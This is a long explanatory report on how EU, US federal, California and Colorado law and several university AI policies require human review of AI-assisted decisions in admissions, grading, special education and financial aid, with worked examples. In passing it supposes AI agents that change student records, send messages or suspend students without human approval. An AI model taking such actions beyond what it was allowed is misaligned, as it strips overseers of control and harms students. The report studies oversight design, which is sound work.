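A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before putting the system on the market, and a university should ask to see them. The university should also monitor how its own staff use AI. Eduverse points out that an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by changing what an AI system is used for. If an admissions officer has a general-purpose chatbot rank applicants, the university may take on duties that would otherwise fall to a specialist vendor.

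### Draft guidelines and a later deadline

The Commission had to publish guidelines on these classifications by 2 February 2026, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). It missed that date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for consultation in May. CMS's *EU Commission opens public discusson on draft guidelines* says the draft explains the exemption, the exception for profiling, and the registration and monitoring duties that remain for exempt systems. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) says the draft also covers human involvement and agentic systems. Management Solutions expected the Commission to adopt a final version after the consultation closed on 23 June.

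The examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI can help a university classify a product, but IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that they are not exhaustive. A tool that isn't listed is therefore not necessarily exempt.

The high-risk rules for education will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Until then, applicants in the EU depend mainly on data protection law. If the officer rejects 4,500 people based on the ranking alone, Article 22 of the GDPR probably already applies, because under the SCHUFA ruling, producing the score could itself count as the decision.

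### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret the output correctly;
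4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The provider might tell the admissions officer that the score was less reliable for applicants with foreign transcripts, and show her which grades had lowered an applicant's score. The software would also have to let her move an applicant up the list or turn the ranking off.

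These requirements come close to the standard for meaningful review, but Article 14 does not mention time. The officer may be entitled to turn off the ranking, but she would then have 500 hours to review 6,000 unsorted files. Awareness of automation bias also offers only modest protection, and it would probably not have been enough for the Greek teachers in the marking experiment.

Article 14 also does not require a person to approve each output. An institution could argue that it had effective oversight if software issued routine marks while a staff member monitored it and could intervene. Article 22 of the GDPR may still prohibit this.

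### What the university must do

Article 26 of the Act covers the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a university. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support should include enough hours to do the work, though the Act does not set a number. The deployer must also check that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, monitor how the system performs, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. A university must tell applicants if it uses the system to make or assist with decisions about them.

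The admissions office could monitor the ranking by reading 200 randomly chosen files from the 4,500 it would otherwise skip, though the Act does not prescribe this test. The reading would take about 67 hours. If the officer would have admitted ten of those 200 applicants, she could estimate that the office would miss about 225 good candidates by relying on the ranking, with a range of roughly 110 to 400 to allow for chance.

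Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. That is short for admissions, where an applicant rejected in March may still be pursuing a complaint in October, so a university would be wise to keep the logs longer.

A public university must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first using it. Article 27 extends this duty to private bodies that provide public services, and Eduverse says educational institutions typically fall into one of these two groups. The assessment must describe how the university will use the system, who might suffer harm, how humans will oversee it, and what the university will do if something goes wrong. This falls short of Ben Green's proposal because the university has to describe the oversight but doesn't have to show that it works.

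Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The university must explain clearly what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. For the applicant ranked 4,200th, an honest explanation would be that the software gave him a low score and nobody read his file. Article 86 does not entitle him to a new decision, but he could use the explanation to challenge the rejection under Article 22 of the GDPR.

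Eduverse lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches of these duties. Each EU country decides how far public bodies can be fined, so the penalties may deter vendors more than state universities.

### Decisions that US federal law gives to people

American law required people to make some education decisions long before AI could draft them, most clearly in special education. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), a group of qualified professionals and the child's parent determine whether the child has a disability that qualifies for special education, and they may not use any single measure as the only criterion. A second rule gives decisions about the child's placement, such as a regular or a separate classroom, to a group that includes the parents and people who know the child, understand the evaluation results and know the available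 placements.

Software that estimates an 82% chance of dyslexia can therefore inform the group but can't make the determination. When the group considers whether a child has a specific learning disability, each member must also certify in writing whether the report reflects their own conclusion, and write a separate statement if it does not. This helps guard against the group submitting a shared draft that its members don't fully agree with.

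An AI-written education plan can cause legal trouble if staff treat it as settled before the meeting. In *Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004), a federal appeals court found that a Tennessee school district had broken the law by deciding on a child's programme in advance, which left the parents no real chance to take part. The case did not involve software, but the reasoning would also apply if a computer drafted the plan and the team merely read it aloud.

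The IDEA also protects students during disputes. Before a school changes a child's placement, it must give the parents written notice describing the assessments and records it relied on, which would include any AI-generated score. If the parents challenge the change in a formal hearing, the child normally stays in the current placement until the dispute ends. At Australian Catholic University, by contrast, the student went without her result while the university investigated.

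In US federal financial aid, a formula set by Congress calculates how much a family can afford, using income from two years earlier, and nobody needs to approve each calculation. The result may be badly wrong if a parent has since lost her job. Section 479A of the Higher Education Act therefore lets a financial aid administrator adjust the figures case by case, with adequate documentation. This power is known as professional judgement. An institution may not have a policy of refusing all requests for adjustment.

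Here the law automates ordinary cases and leaves exceptions to a person. An agent could collect the letter from the parent's employer and calculate a proposed adjustment. Letting it grant or refuse the request would be hard to reconcile with a power that Congress gave to an administrator, although the statute does not mention AI. Federal regulations also require institutions to separate authorising aid payments from making them, so that no single office does both for the same student. An agent with access to both offices' systems would weaken that protection even if the offices remained formally separate.

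The Supreme Court held in *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) that a public school must normally tell a student what it accuses her of and let her give her side before even a short suspension. An AI agent that suspended students based on a camera alert would skip both steps.

The U.S. Department of Education's guidance on AI is broader and weaker than these rules. A letter it sent to grant recipients in July 2025 allows them to spend federal money on AI for teaching materials, tutoring and college advice, within existing law. The letter says educators should lead the use of AI, and that AI should support teachers and advisers, not replace them. In 2023, under the previous administration, the Department also recommended keeping "humans in the loop". Neither document requires a person to approve particular decisions. None of this federal law requires a person to read a university application either, although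 the ban on discrimination in civil rights law applies whether software or an officer ranks the applicants.

### California's three tests for human involvement

California's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that use this technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains.

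The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, she must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

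For the first 1,500 applicants, the admissions officer probably passes all three tests if she understands the score. For the other 4,500, she fails the second test because she has not looked at their files. The technology has therefore replaced human decision-making for some applicants but not others, much as class size determined which English students got their teachers' grades in 2020.

If the officer's review meets the tests in every case, the tool falls outside these rules. A business therefore has a good reason to make its reviews real, but also a reason to describe superficial reviews as thorough. The tests set no error rate or minimum reading time, so an investigator would have to check what the officer opened and how often she disagreed with the ranking.

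If the rules do apply, the business has to notify applicants beforehand and explain on request how it used the technology. Applicants can also opt out in some circumstances. The business need not offer an opt-out if it lets applicants appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. It also need not offer one for an admissions tool that assesses how well an applicant would perform, provided the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. Businesses would try to use this second exception for many ranking tools, so an applicant may learn about the software without being able to refuse it.

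Syrenis, a privacy software company, lists the education decisions that count as significant under California's regulations: admission to a programme, the award of credentials such as degrees, and suspension or expulsion. Individual grades and transfer credit are not on the list, although either could decide whether a student graduates. The California Privacy Protection Agency removed references to AI from the regulations, which apply to computation of any kind, so a fixed formula like Ofqual's could be covered.

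Most Californian students will nevertheless benefit little from these rules. While drafting them, the California Privacy Protection Agency said in a fact sheet that the underlying privacy law generally does not apply to nonprofit organisations or government agencies. The rules therefore leave out the state's public universities, school districts and private nonprofit universities such as Stanford, though they would cover a large for-profit college.

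### Colorado's law after delay and repeal

Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024. Its start date moved from February to June 2026, and the legislature then replaced it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both versions, told CBS News (2026) that the original was "pretty aggressive". Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, notes that the new law drops the requirements for risk-management programmes and impact assessments, along with the duty of reasonable care.

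The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas including education enrolment and opportunity. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, and the Act lists ranking and scoring as ways it can do so. Having a human reader therefore doesn't exempt the admissions tool. The officer's decisions on the first 1,500 applicants could also be covered if the score influenced her.

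The Act excludes tools that staff use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. It also excludes classroom personalisation and routine academic administration that do not materially influence a consequential decision. This test for whether a tool "only drafts" is more explicit than Europe's. A summary of an application is exempt, but one that ends with "weak candidate, 41 out of 100" probably isn't.

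The university must tell applicants that it uses the tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in it in plain language. The rejected applicant can then ask the university to correct factual errors in his data, but not to change opinions, predictions or scores. He can also ask for meaningful human review, which the university must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

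Colorado defines that review more strictly than California defines human involvement. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's limitations and the main factors behind its result. Rechecking and confirming the score would not meet this standard, because the primary evidence is the application. But applicants get this review only after a rejection and only if they request it, so if 100 of the 4,500 applicants whose applications were not read request it, the other 4,400 applications remain unread.

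The law also requires developers to notify institutions directly, not just through release notes, of software updates likely to affect a tool's output or intended use. Institutions must keep compliance records, which may include the version of the tool they used, for three years.

Universities subject to FERPA can use their existing student records procedures to meet many of these duties, as long as they offer a reasonable way to request corrections and reconsideration. This avoids duplicate paperwork but works poorly for admissions, because FERPA protects people who have attended the institution, and a rejected applicant normally has no right to a FERPA hearing.

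The Act has no general exemption for nonprofits, so it probably covers a private university in Denver, whereas a similar one in California would not be covered. Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law, which is writing the detailed rules, believes the Act does not apply to state and local governments. That would exclude public universities and school districts. But the Act refers to a "district complaint or appeal process", which suggests that legislators expected it to cover public schools.

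The Department's August draft presumed that a ranking had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome matched it, unless the institution could show otherwise, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Putting the burden on the institution is sensible because a university, unlike an applicant, can keep evidence of how its officer decided. National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) says the October version moved closer to California's standard but still included a rebuttable presumption.

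Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026, but enforcement may be delayed again. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI has challenged the law and has 28 days after the rules' adoption to ask a court to block it. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, since the Act gives applicants no new right to sue.

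### Four ways to use the same ranking

The admissions office could change how it uses the software without changing the software. The table applies if each law covers the institution and the EU's high-risk rules are in force.

| What happens to the 6,000 applications | EU AI Act | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone below rank 1,500 | High-risk | Covered | Covered |
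| Officer reads the top 1,500 and rejects the rest unread | High-risk | Covered for those she does not read | Covered |
| Officer reads every file with the score in view | High-risk | Not covered if she passes the three tests | Covered where the score affects the outcome |
| Officer decides on every file, then the software flags decisions that look inconsistent | High-risk, because it still profiles applicants | Not covered if she passes the three tests | Covered where a flag affects the outcome |

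California's approach gives the office an incentive to move down the table, because the rules no longer apply once its officers read carefully. But the officer in the third row may still be anchored by the score, and California would treat her the same as the officer in the fourth row, who decided before seeing it. Colorado's test accounts for that difference better, but it is harder to apply because someone has to determine whether the score changed the officer's mind.

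The EU's approach is easier to predict, since the university knows before buying the tool that it will be high-risk. It also gives an office in the fourth row, whose use of AI is fairly safe, many of the same duties as one in the first row. Some universities may decide that the extra check is not worth the paperwork.

A public university in California or Colorado could probably choose the option in the first row without breaking either state's automated-decision law. If it wants an officer to read the applications, it has to require that in its own policy.

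## United States University's AI policy, clause by clause

United States University, which teaches nursing, education, business and other subjects online and in person, sets detailed rules for human review in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. The policy specifies what reviewers of AI output must look at, what they must be able to change and what the university must record.

The policy is part of United States University's *General Catalog 2026-2027* (2026). The previous edition, *General Catalog 2025-2026*, listed a much shorter policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Its one general sentence on decisions called for AI to enhance human judgement and not replace it. The earlier policy gave reviewers no specific duties and required no record of their decisions.

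### The accountable human

The new policy defines an "accountable human" as a person with suitable authority and subject knowledge who reviews AI-supported work, exercises independent judgement and remains responsible for the result. This definition covers two of the four parts of meaningful review, competence and authority. A later clause covers the third, information, but no clause covers the fourth, time.

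The definition of the accountable human includes the duty to exercise independent judgement, but the clauses that assign reviews use other terms, such as "the person responsible", "responsible reviewer" and "qualified person". Although these presumably all mean the accountable human, a clerk who approved a wrong record change without thinking could argue that the definition did not apply to her. The university could prevent that argument by using the defined term throughout.

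The policy is clearer about grading. It requires faculty to review "the underlying work" and make the final judgement themselves. The University of Melbourne's guidelines only imply that a lecturer must read the essay as well as the AI's comments on it.

### Five risk levels

An AI governance committee approves the riskier uses. The policy classifies uses rather than products, so one chatbot can fall into several levels.

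| Level | Examples | Permission needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited unless explicitly approved | Autonomous high-impact decisions; restricted data without approval | A written, narrow exception from the committee |
| Low risk | Brainstorming; summarising public material | Training and an approved tool |
| Moderate risk | Internal drafts; automation that does not influence high-impact decisions | A named owner, checks on data and accuracy, and approval through a process the committee chooses |
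| High impact | Advising alerts; support for academic or financial aid decisions | Full committee review and specialist reviews; a person keeps final authority |
| Enterprise-critical | Agents that act in outside systems; high-volume systems | A committee decision, an accountable executive, a controlled pilot, monitoring and periodic renewal |

An adviser can ask a chatbot to summarise a public web page about aid deadlines as a low-risk use. Asking it which of her students may lose their aid is at least a high-impact use because it involves identifiable student data, unless the committee documents a reason to classify it differently.

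The committee must receive a packet of 20 items before a high-impact use can begin. The packet includes the decisions staff may not delegate, a human backup plan, the tool's required accuracy and how to shut it down. A material change of model also requires a new assessment, and Poudyal's three triggers might not cover that case.

United States University's policy bans autonomous high-impact decisions by default, whereas the University of St. Thomas's tiers prohibit nothing. The committee can grant exceptions, but each must have an expiry date and a specific purpose, and none can waive legal, accreditation or due-process requirements.

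### Decisions that AI may only inform

Section 11.2 lists the final decisions that AI "may inform but may not independently make". They concern:

- admissions, enrolment status, withdrawal and graduation;
- grades, competency, academic standing and transfer credit;
- eligibility for financial aid, including satisfactory academic progress;
- clinical and field placements, disability accommodations and student conduct;
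- access to a university service or opportunity.

This list is broader than California's, which leaves out individual grades and transfer credit. But it covers only *final* decisions, and a student can suffer serious harm before anyone makes one. A hold on results during an investigation, like the one at Australian Catholic University, might fall outside this clause. For remote proctoring, United States University requires a qualified person to review the software's warning before anyone makes an allegation. It would make sense to extend that rule to detectors used on coursework.

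Anyone who makes a decision on the list must review the relevant source information, consider context that the model did not have, and have the authority to override the model's recommendation.

### A risk flag and a student's financial aid

Financial aid is a good test of these duties because the standard is mostly arithmetic. Students who receive US federal aid must make satisfactory academic progress. The Department of Education's regulation *Satisfactory academic progress* requires colleges to set a minimum grade average. For most programmes measured in credits, they must also set a minimum pace, which is credits completed divided by credits attempted. United States University's *Satisfactory Academic Progress* sets the minimum grade average for undergraduates at 2.0 and the minimum pace at 66.67%.

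Suppose an AI system flags an undergraduate as having failed the standard. Her grade average is 2.6, but the system shows she has completed only 23 of the 36 credits she attempted, a pace of 63.9%.

The aid officer should first check the date. Federal Student Aid's *School Determined Requirements*, part of the federal handbook for aid offices, lets a college check progress as often as it likes but allows the official review only at the end of a payment period, usually a term. United States University's *Satisfactory Academic Progress* (2024), an internal procedure, sets that review at the end of each 16-week semester. If the flag appears in week eight, the student cannot have failed that semester's review yet. The AI policy lets staff use a risk flag to offer support, but not to punish a student or create an unapproved barrier to eligibility. An adviser could call the student to offer help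 but should not change her aid status.

Now suppose the flag appears at the end of the semester. The officer opens the student's transfer file and finds six credits from a community college. The university had accepted them towards her degree, but nobody had entered them in the system. Accepted transfer credits count as both attempted and completed, so her pace becomes:

(23 + 6) / (36 + 6) = 29 / 42 = 69.0%

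The student has met the standard. The system had calculated correctly from incomplete data, so an officer who only rechecked its arithmetic would have confirmed the wrong result. The duty to review source information helps here only if it covers the transfer file as well as the figures on the screen.

The missing credits are also context that the model lacked, but other context may be irrelevant to this decision. If the student's pace really was 63.9% because her mother had died, she still failed the standard, since the regulation requires colleges to apply it consistently. Her bereavement can be considered if she later appeals the loss of her aid. The officer can therefore override a wrong flag but cannot excuse a student from the standard. The AI policy does not explain this difference, and an officer who misunderstood it could pay aid to an ineligible student.

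It is also unclear which office has the final say. The AI policy makes financial aid staff responsible for decisions on academic progress, while the 2024 procedure has the registrar's office notify students who fail. If the aid officer rejects the flag, she needs to be sure the registrar's office will not send the notice anyway.

### What a wrong warning costs

If the officer had confirmed the flag, the university would have placed the student on warning for one semester. Students on warning may still receive federal aid, but a student who fails again at the end of that semester faces dismissal.

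Suppose she attempts 12 credits the next semester and completes six. Even with the transfer credits, her pace falls to 35 out of 54, or 64.8%. This should be her first failure and lead to a warning. Because of the earlier mistake, the university would treat it as her second and dismiss her.

The catalogue does not let students appeal a warning, but the AI policy requires a way to correct inaccurate data and to seek "human review or appeal" of an adverse decision. The two rules are compatible if the student can ask someone to add the missing credits and review the warning without filing a formal appeal. But if she reads only the page on academic progress, she will probably conclude that she can do nothing. FERPA might also help her, since missing credits are a recording error, not an academic judgement.

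A dismissed student can appeal within 30 calendar days. According to the catalogue, a committee then makes recommendations and the registrar replies within 30 business days. In the 2024 procedure, the committee makes the final decision and the student hears within 15 business days. The university may have changed its process without updating both documents. Until the documents agree, an auditor checking that a person made the final decision cannot be sure who should have made it.

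Delay can also cost the student money. Colleges may recalculate progress after correcting a grade, but they don't have to. If they do, the federal handbook lets them pay a Pell Grant, the main federal grant for students with low incomes, only during the payment period immediately after the affected evaluation. If a college corrects an autumn grade after the spring term has ended, it can no longer pay that student's spring grant.

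All of these calculations can be done without AI, and federal rules do not require a person to approve each one. In one of the handbook's examples, a college "automatically places" a student on warning. The AI policy defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs, so it may not apply to a fixed script that divides 23 by 36. If it doesn't, the university would require a person to review the AI's flag but not the script's, even though both relied on the same incomplete record.

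### Approving each kind of action

Suppose the university wants an agent to handle these flags. An agent that can change records, send messages or submit forms needs explicit approval for "each action scope". The policy does not define the phrase, but it most naturally means a particular kind of action in a particular system. The agent might need separate approvals to:

1. read students' credit totals;
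2. draft a message to a student;
3. send the message;
4. change her aid status.

With just the first two, the agent can only write drafts. The third lets it contact a student before anyone has checked the transfer file. If the message announces a warning, an aid officer should probably review it before it goes out, because the policy makes qualified staff responsible for adverse communications about aid.

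The protection depends on how narrowly the committee describes each scope. An approval to "manage progress alerts" could include all four actions without anyone considering whether the agent should be able to change aid status.

Approving an agent's scope also differs from approving each of its actions. The committee might give an agent a single approval to send reminders, and the agent could then send 2,000. The policy separately requires human confirmation for "consequential actions", along with technical limits such as narrow permissions, so the aid officer in the example would still have to confirm each change of status.

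### What the decision record can prove

For each high-impact decision, the university's records must identify five things. The table shows what they might contain after the officer rejected the flag.

| Required item | Useful entry |
|---|---|
| AI contribution | End-of-semester flag showing a pace of 63.9%, from 23 of 36 credits |
| Responsible reviewer | The aid officer's name |
| Final action | No warning; the student's correct pace is 69.0% |
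| Material override | The officer rejected the flag because six transfer credits were missing |
| Notice provided | A message telling the student about the correction |

Another clause requires enough information to reconstruct the case, including the system's version and data sources. This matters if a vendor has changed the model by the time the student complains.

United States University has to keep a record of both the AI's contribution and the final action, so it can calculate how often people override the AI. The grade history in Canvas may not allow this. The student could probably also inspect the record under FERPA.

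The record is much weaker evidence when the officer agrees with the AI. The entry would then contain the flag, her name, the warning and the notice, whether or not she had opened the transfer file. The policy requires the university to record the AI's data sources but not what the reviewer read or why she agreed.

A short additional entry would help, such as "checked transcript and transfer file; no missing credits". An officer could write this without checking either file, but an auditor could compare the entry with the log of files the officer opened. The University of Jamestown's *UJ AI Governance and Framework* requires evaluators themselves to document any AI support they used in a decision, and holds them personally accountable for that decision.

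### "May not" and "should not" at Lander University

In the provisional text of *AI Governance and Responsible Use* (2026), Lander University in South Carolina said that AI tools "may not serve as the sole or determinative basis" for high-impact decisions. The version its trustees approved says "should not" instead of "may not", a small change that can affect what an auditor can enforce.

The policy doesn't define "may not" or "should not". If a clause says "may not", an auditor who finds that an AI score determined an admissions decision can report a breach, even if a person signed the decision. "Should not" normally expresses a recommendation. The auditor can ask the admissions office why it didn't follow the recommendation, but the office can reply that it had a good reason and that the clause left it a choice.

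The change might have been unintentional. Many of the other edits only improve the style, and the revision history does not explain this one. But the adopted policy still uses "may not" elsewhere, including in a new misconduct clause that forbids staff to use a detector's output as the "primary basis" for a finding. An office that wanted more freedom could argue that the trustees would have written "may not" for other decisions too if they had meant the same thing.

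The adopted policy still has binding rules. It "requires meaningful human review and deliberation" for high-impact decisions that rely on AI entirely or in part. Frontline staff "must not" substitute AI output for professional judgement in decisions about individuals. The policy still prohibits "relying solely" on AI for decisions about student admission, financial aid, discipline or academic standing.

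The policy bans relying solely on AI, but it only recommends against letting AI be determinative, because the trustees softened that clause. If an admissions officer looks at a score of 41 out of 100, glances at the applicant's school and rejects him, she has not relied solely on the score, even if the score was determinative. An auditor would have to show that her review was not meaningful or that she had replaced her own judgement with the AI's, which is harder than showing that the score settled the case.

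The auditor would also have little documentation to examine. Deans and directors must make sure staff document their review of AI analysis in decisions about programmes and departments, but the policy sets no similar requirement for decisions about individual students. Even the stronger verb would have been hard to enforce without records of those reviews.

Another problem is that the adopted document gives 19 May 2026 as its effective date, although the trustees approved it on 1 September. The provisional text lists 19 May as the date of the first draft, so someone may have put it in the wrong field. An auditor examining a July admissions decision would first have to find out whether the policy was in force at the time.

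United States University's policy states that AI "may not" be the sole basis for important decisions about students. Aspen University's *AU Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence* has an almost identical sentence, but uses "should not". The weaker wording is less surprising in a position statement, which expresses a commitment and might not be a binding rule.

The University of Montana's *UM AI Data Protection Standard* states that AI output "must not replace required human oversight" in high-risk decisions. The wording is mandatory, but it covers only oversight that is already required. If no other rule requires a person to review transfer credit, for example, an office that removes the review has not replaced any required oversight. A draft policy at the University of Colorado provides that using AI does not change who has the authority to make a decision, so a decision that belonged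 to the registrar stays with her. The draft also requires oversight in proportion to the risk, so someone still has to decide how carefully she must review each case.

### How a rubber stamp passes

These policies use three main tests to decide whether a person played a large enough part in a decision. Suppose the aid officer has 200 flags to review at the end of the semester, and her screen shows each student's grade average beside the flag.

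| What happens | AI is not the sole basis | AI is not the determinative basis | A person makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software changes each student's status by itself | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The officer confirms all 200 flags in half an hour | Passes on a literal reading | Fails | Passes |
| The officer checks each transcript and transfer file before she decides | Passes | Passes | Passes |

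In the second row, she spends about nine seconds on each student. She can still claim that the AI was not the sole basis, because she also saw the grade average. A stricter auditor could reply that she added no judgement of her own. The EU's data protection authorities take that view, but a university's policy has to adopt it too for its staff to follow it.

The second test is whether the AI's output settled the outcome. It did if the officer would have confirmed the opposite recommendation just as quickly. This is close to the question in the SCHUFA case.

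It is hard to prove what the officer would have done. One confirmed flag is weak evidence, but a batch can be convincing. If the files of five of the 200 students clearly showed missing transfer credits and she confirmed those flags too, she was probably not checking the files. The test can also be unfair to a careful reviewer. If an accurate flag leads her to a problem that she verifies herself, one could argue that the AI determined the result, because she would otherwise have missed the problem. A policy should therefore define "determinative" as settling the outcome without an independent check of the evidence.

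The third test is the easiest to audit, because a log can record who clicked "confirm". It is useful when the main concern is an agent that changes records without permission, but it provides no evidence that the person considered the decision.

United States University's policy combines the first and third tests. The officer in the second row could pass both and would still have broken the policy, because she did not review the source information. The requirement to review it is the policy's most useful clause for an auditor, who only has to establish which information was relevant and whether the officer opened it. The auditor does not have to guess how she reached her decision or what she would have done without the AI.

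The university could strengthen the clause further by listing the files for each type of decision. For academic progress, these might be the transcript, the transfer file and any pending grade changes. For a grade, the list would include the student's work. It would also help an honest reviewer who did not know where to look for the missing credits.

### What the policies leave out

Neither United States University nor Lander sets a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per person. Suppose the aid office has 20 hours to review 400 flags, or three minutes for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, staff can either check 120 cases properly and leave 280 unchecked, or rush all 400.

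It would be better to estimate the workload before approving the system than to set a fixed minimum review time, because some cases take only a minute. United States University's approval packet already covers staffing, so the committee could ask how many cases the office expects and how long a proper review takes. If the reviews would take 67 hours and the office has 20, the committee should not approve the system on the assumption that staff will review every flag.

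The policy also doesn't require reviewers to make a preliminary judgement before seeing the AI's output, or require the university to test whether reviewers notice mistakes, for example by planting errors. System owners must document overrides, false positives and false negatives, but these figures mainly describe the tool rather than the reviewers.

The policy also does not name anyone independent to check compliance. The committee that approves high-impact systems also maintains the decision and incident records. The annual review of the policy uses audits, among other evidence, but no clause specifies who carries them out or how often. System owners do not have to publish their figures, so students cannot easily learn whether reviewers ever disagree with the software.

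A published policy shows what a university has promised, but its staff may act differently, as the gap between Australian Catholic University's guidance on detectors and its reported practice suggests. Staff may not know the rule, may not have time to follow it, or may take "review" to mean a quick look at the screen.

An auditor could learn much more from 50 of United States University's decisions than from its policy. She might choose 25 in which staff overrode the AI and 25 in which they agreed with it, then look for the five required items in each record. She could also check the access log to see whether the reviewer opened the source files before deciding. If reviewers opened the files in 24 of the overrides but only six of the agreements, the university would know that when staff accepted the AI's recommendation, they usually did so without looking at the evidence.

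## University rules for AI agents, and when they prohibit autonomous action

An auditor who samples United States University's decisions can check what each reviewer opened before deciding. If an agent changes a student's record on its own, there is no reviewer to check, and the audit can begin only after the change takes effect. A university therefore has to decide in advance which actions an agent may take without approval.

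Some universities prohibit whole classes of autonomous action, while others allow agents but review the riskier ones before they are used. IT and security offices tend to write these rules. They know the systems well but don't normally decide questions such as how long a student can reasonably wait for a grade.

### Prohibitions at Vermont, Kansas and Missouri

The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Dos and Do Nots*, last updated on 31 August 2026, contains the clearest ban. It prohibits staff from letting an agent perform "any unsupervised actions involving sensitive data, financial actions, or system changes" and from letting AI make autonomous decisions about people. Any reasonable reading of "sensitive data" would include student records, which the university's *Agentic AI Guidance* lists among the data that staff may not put into prompts or workflows without explicit approval.

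The word "unsupervised" is somewhat ambiguous. A clerk who watches an agent change 200 addresses on her screen is supervising it, but the agent can save a wrong address before she reacts. The guidance partly addresses this by requiring human oversight of data changes and external communications, and by telling staff to approve important actions before they occur. The rule about people is harder to apply because it covers any output that could affect a human or is "related to" one, which could include a seminar room booking. Vermont labels both pages early releases and warns that they may change.

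The University of Kansas' *AI Agents*, a June 2026 advisory, has a narrower ban. Staff may not let an agent take over a session that a person has already logged in to on a critical university system. Kansas names clinical, HR, finance and research systems as examples but not the student information system. A cautious registrar would assume that it counts too, but the university should add it to the list.

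Kansas does not ban agents from official work such as grading, admissions and advising, but it advises departments to complete a documented review before deploying one. A clerk who used a browser agent in the finance system without this review would break the rule, while an admissions office could use an agent that the university's security and compliance staff had examined.

A May 2026 article from the University of Missouri System tells staff to require human review before any action suggested by an AI is carried out. It is much less clear about whether staff may use agents at all. One sentence tells them not to use agentic features without the institution's explicit approval. Another compares using an agent to giving someone else access, then adds that "doing so" is against the Acceptable Usage Policy. The next paragraph calls agents high risk until approved and advises "extreme caution",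 which makes sense only if staff may use them before approval. The article's list of prohibited or high-risk uses also doesn't specify which of the two applies to agents.

The most coherent reading is that the university bans agents until it approves them, and then requires a person to review each action. But an employee who used an unapproved agent carefully could quote the less strict sentence in her defence. A ban is useful partly because people can tell when they have broken it, which is much harder when the wording is ambiguous.

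### Self-certification and review at Stanford

Stanford University's *AI Security Framework (AISF)* permits AI systems by default because the university wanted to avoid a bottleneck. Anyone who wants to deploy a system within the framework's scope fills in a checklist and classifies the system's risk. The next step depends on the risk and on who supplies the tool.

| Risk | Stanford-built or approved tool | Tool from an unapproved third party |
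|---|---|---|
| Low | Deploy immediately | Data risk assessment |
| Moderate | Deploy immediately | Data risk assessment |
| High | Data risk assessment | Data risk assessment |

Stanford's privacy and security offices conduct the data risk assessment. The university also sorts agents by whether they serve one person, serve a department or interact with people outside the university. That category affects the controls an agent needs but never changes the result in the table.

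Stanford University's *Know Your Risks* classifies a system as high risk if it has any one of several features, including executing steps that affect administrative data (which covers student enrolment and admissions records), acting across systems of record without human oversight, and taking actions that are hard to reverse. Its examples include admissions screening and financial aid decisions. An agent that edits grades would clearly be high risk too.

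An agent that analyses enrolment data is harder to classify. It could be moderate risk because it uses administrative data to inform internal decisions, or high risk if someone thinks its steps "affect" that data. The person who wants to use the agent chooses the risk level, which determines whether anyone else examines the agent before it is used. Stanford calls self-certification an "auditable act" and can discipline people who self-certify inaccurately. The threat of discipline would be more credible if the security office checked a random sample of the checklists each term.

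Stanford calls the framework "not a policy or a mandate", but also says that a system that fails review "shall not be deployed". The framework excludes software that only follows fixed rules, so an automatic hold for an unpaid balance needs no classification. The exclusion is sensible for holds, but it would probably also cover a scoring formula like the one that led to inspections of Dutch students' homes. The framework also leaves grading policy to academic bodies, so a data risk assessment could show that an agent handles grades securely without determining whether it should change them.

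In practice, the two approaches often lead to the same result. Stanford advises staff to require human approval for external communications, deletions and updates to a system of record, so an agent at either Stanford or Vermont should not change a grade alone. The approaches differ more when someone finds a use that the rules don't mention. Vermont's ban requires a person to supervise the agent if the task involves sensitive data or a system change, whereas a user at Stanford can classify the new use as moderate risk and start the same day.

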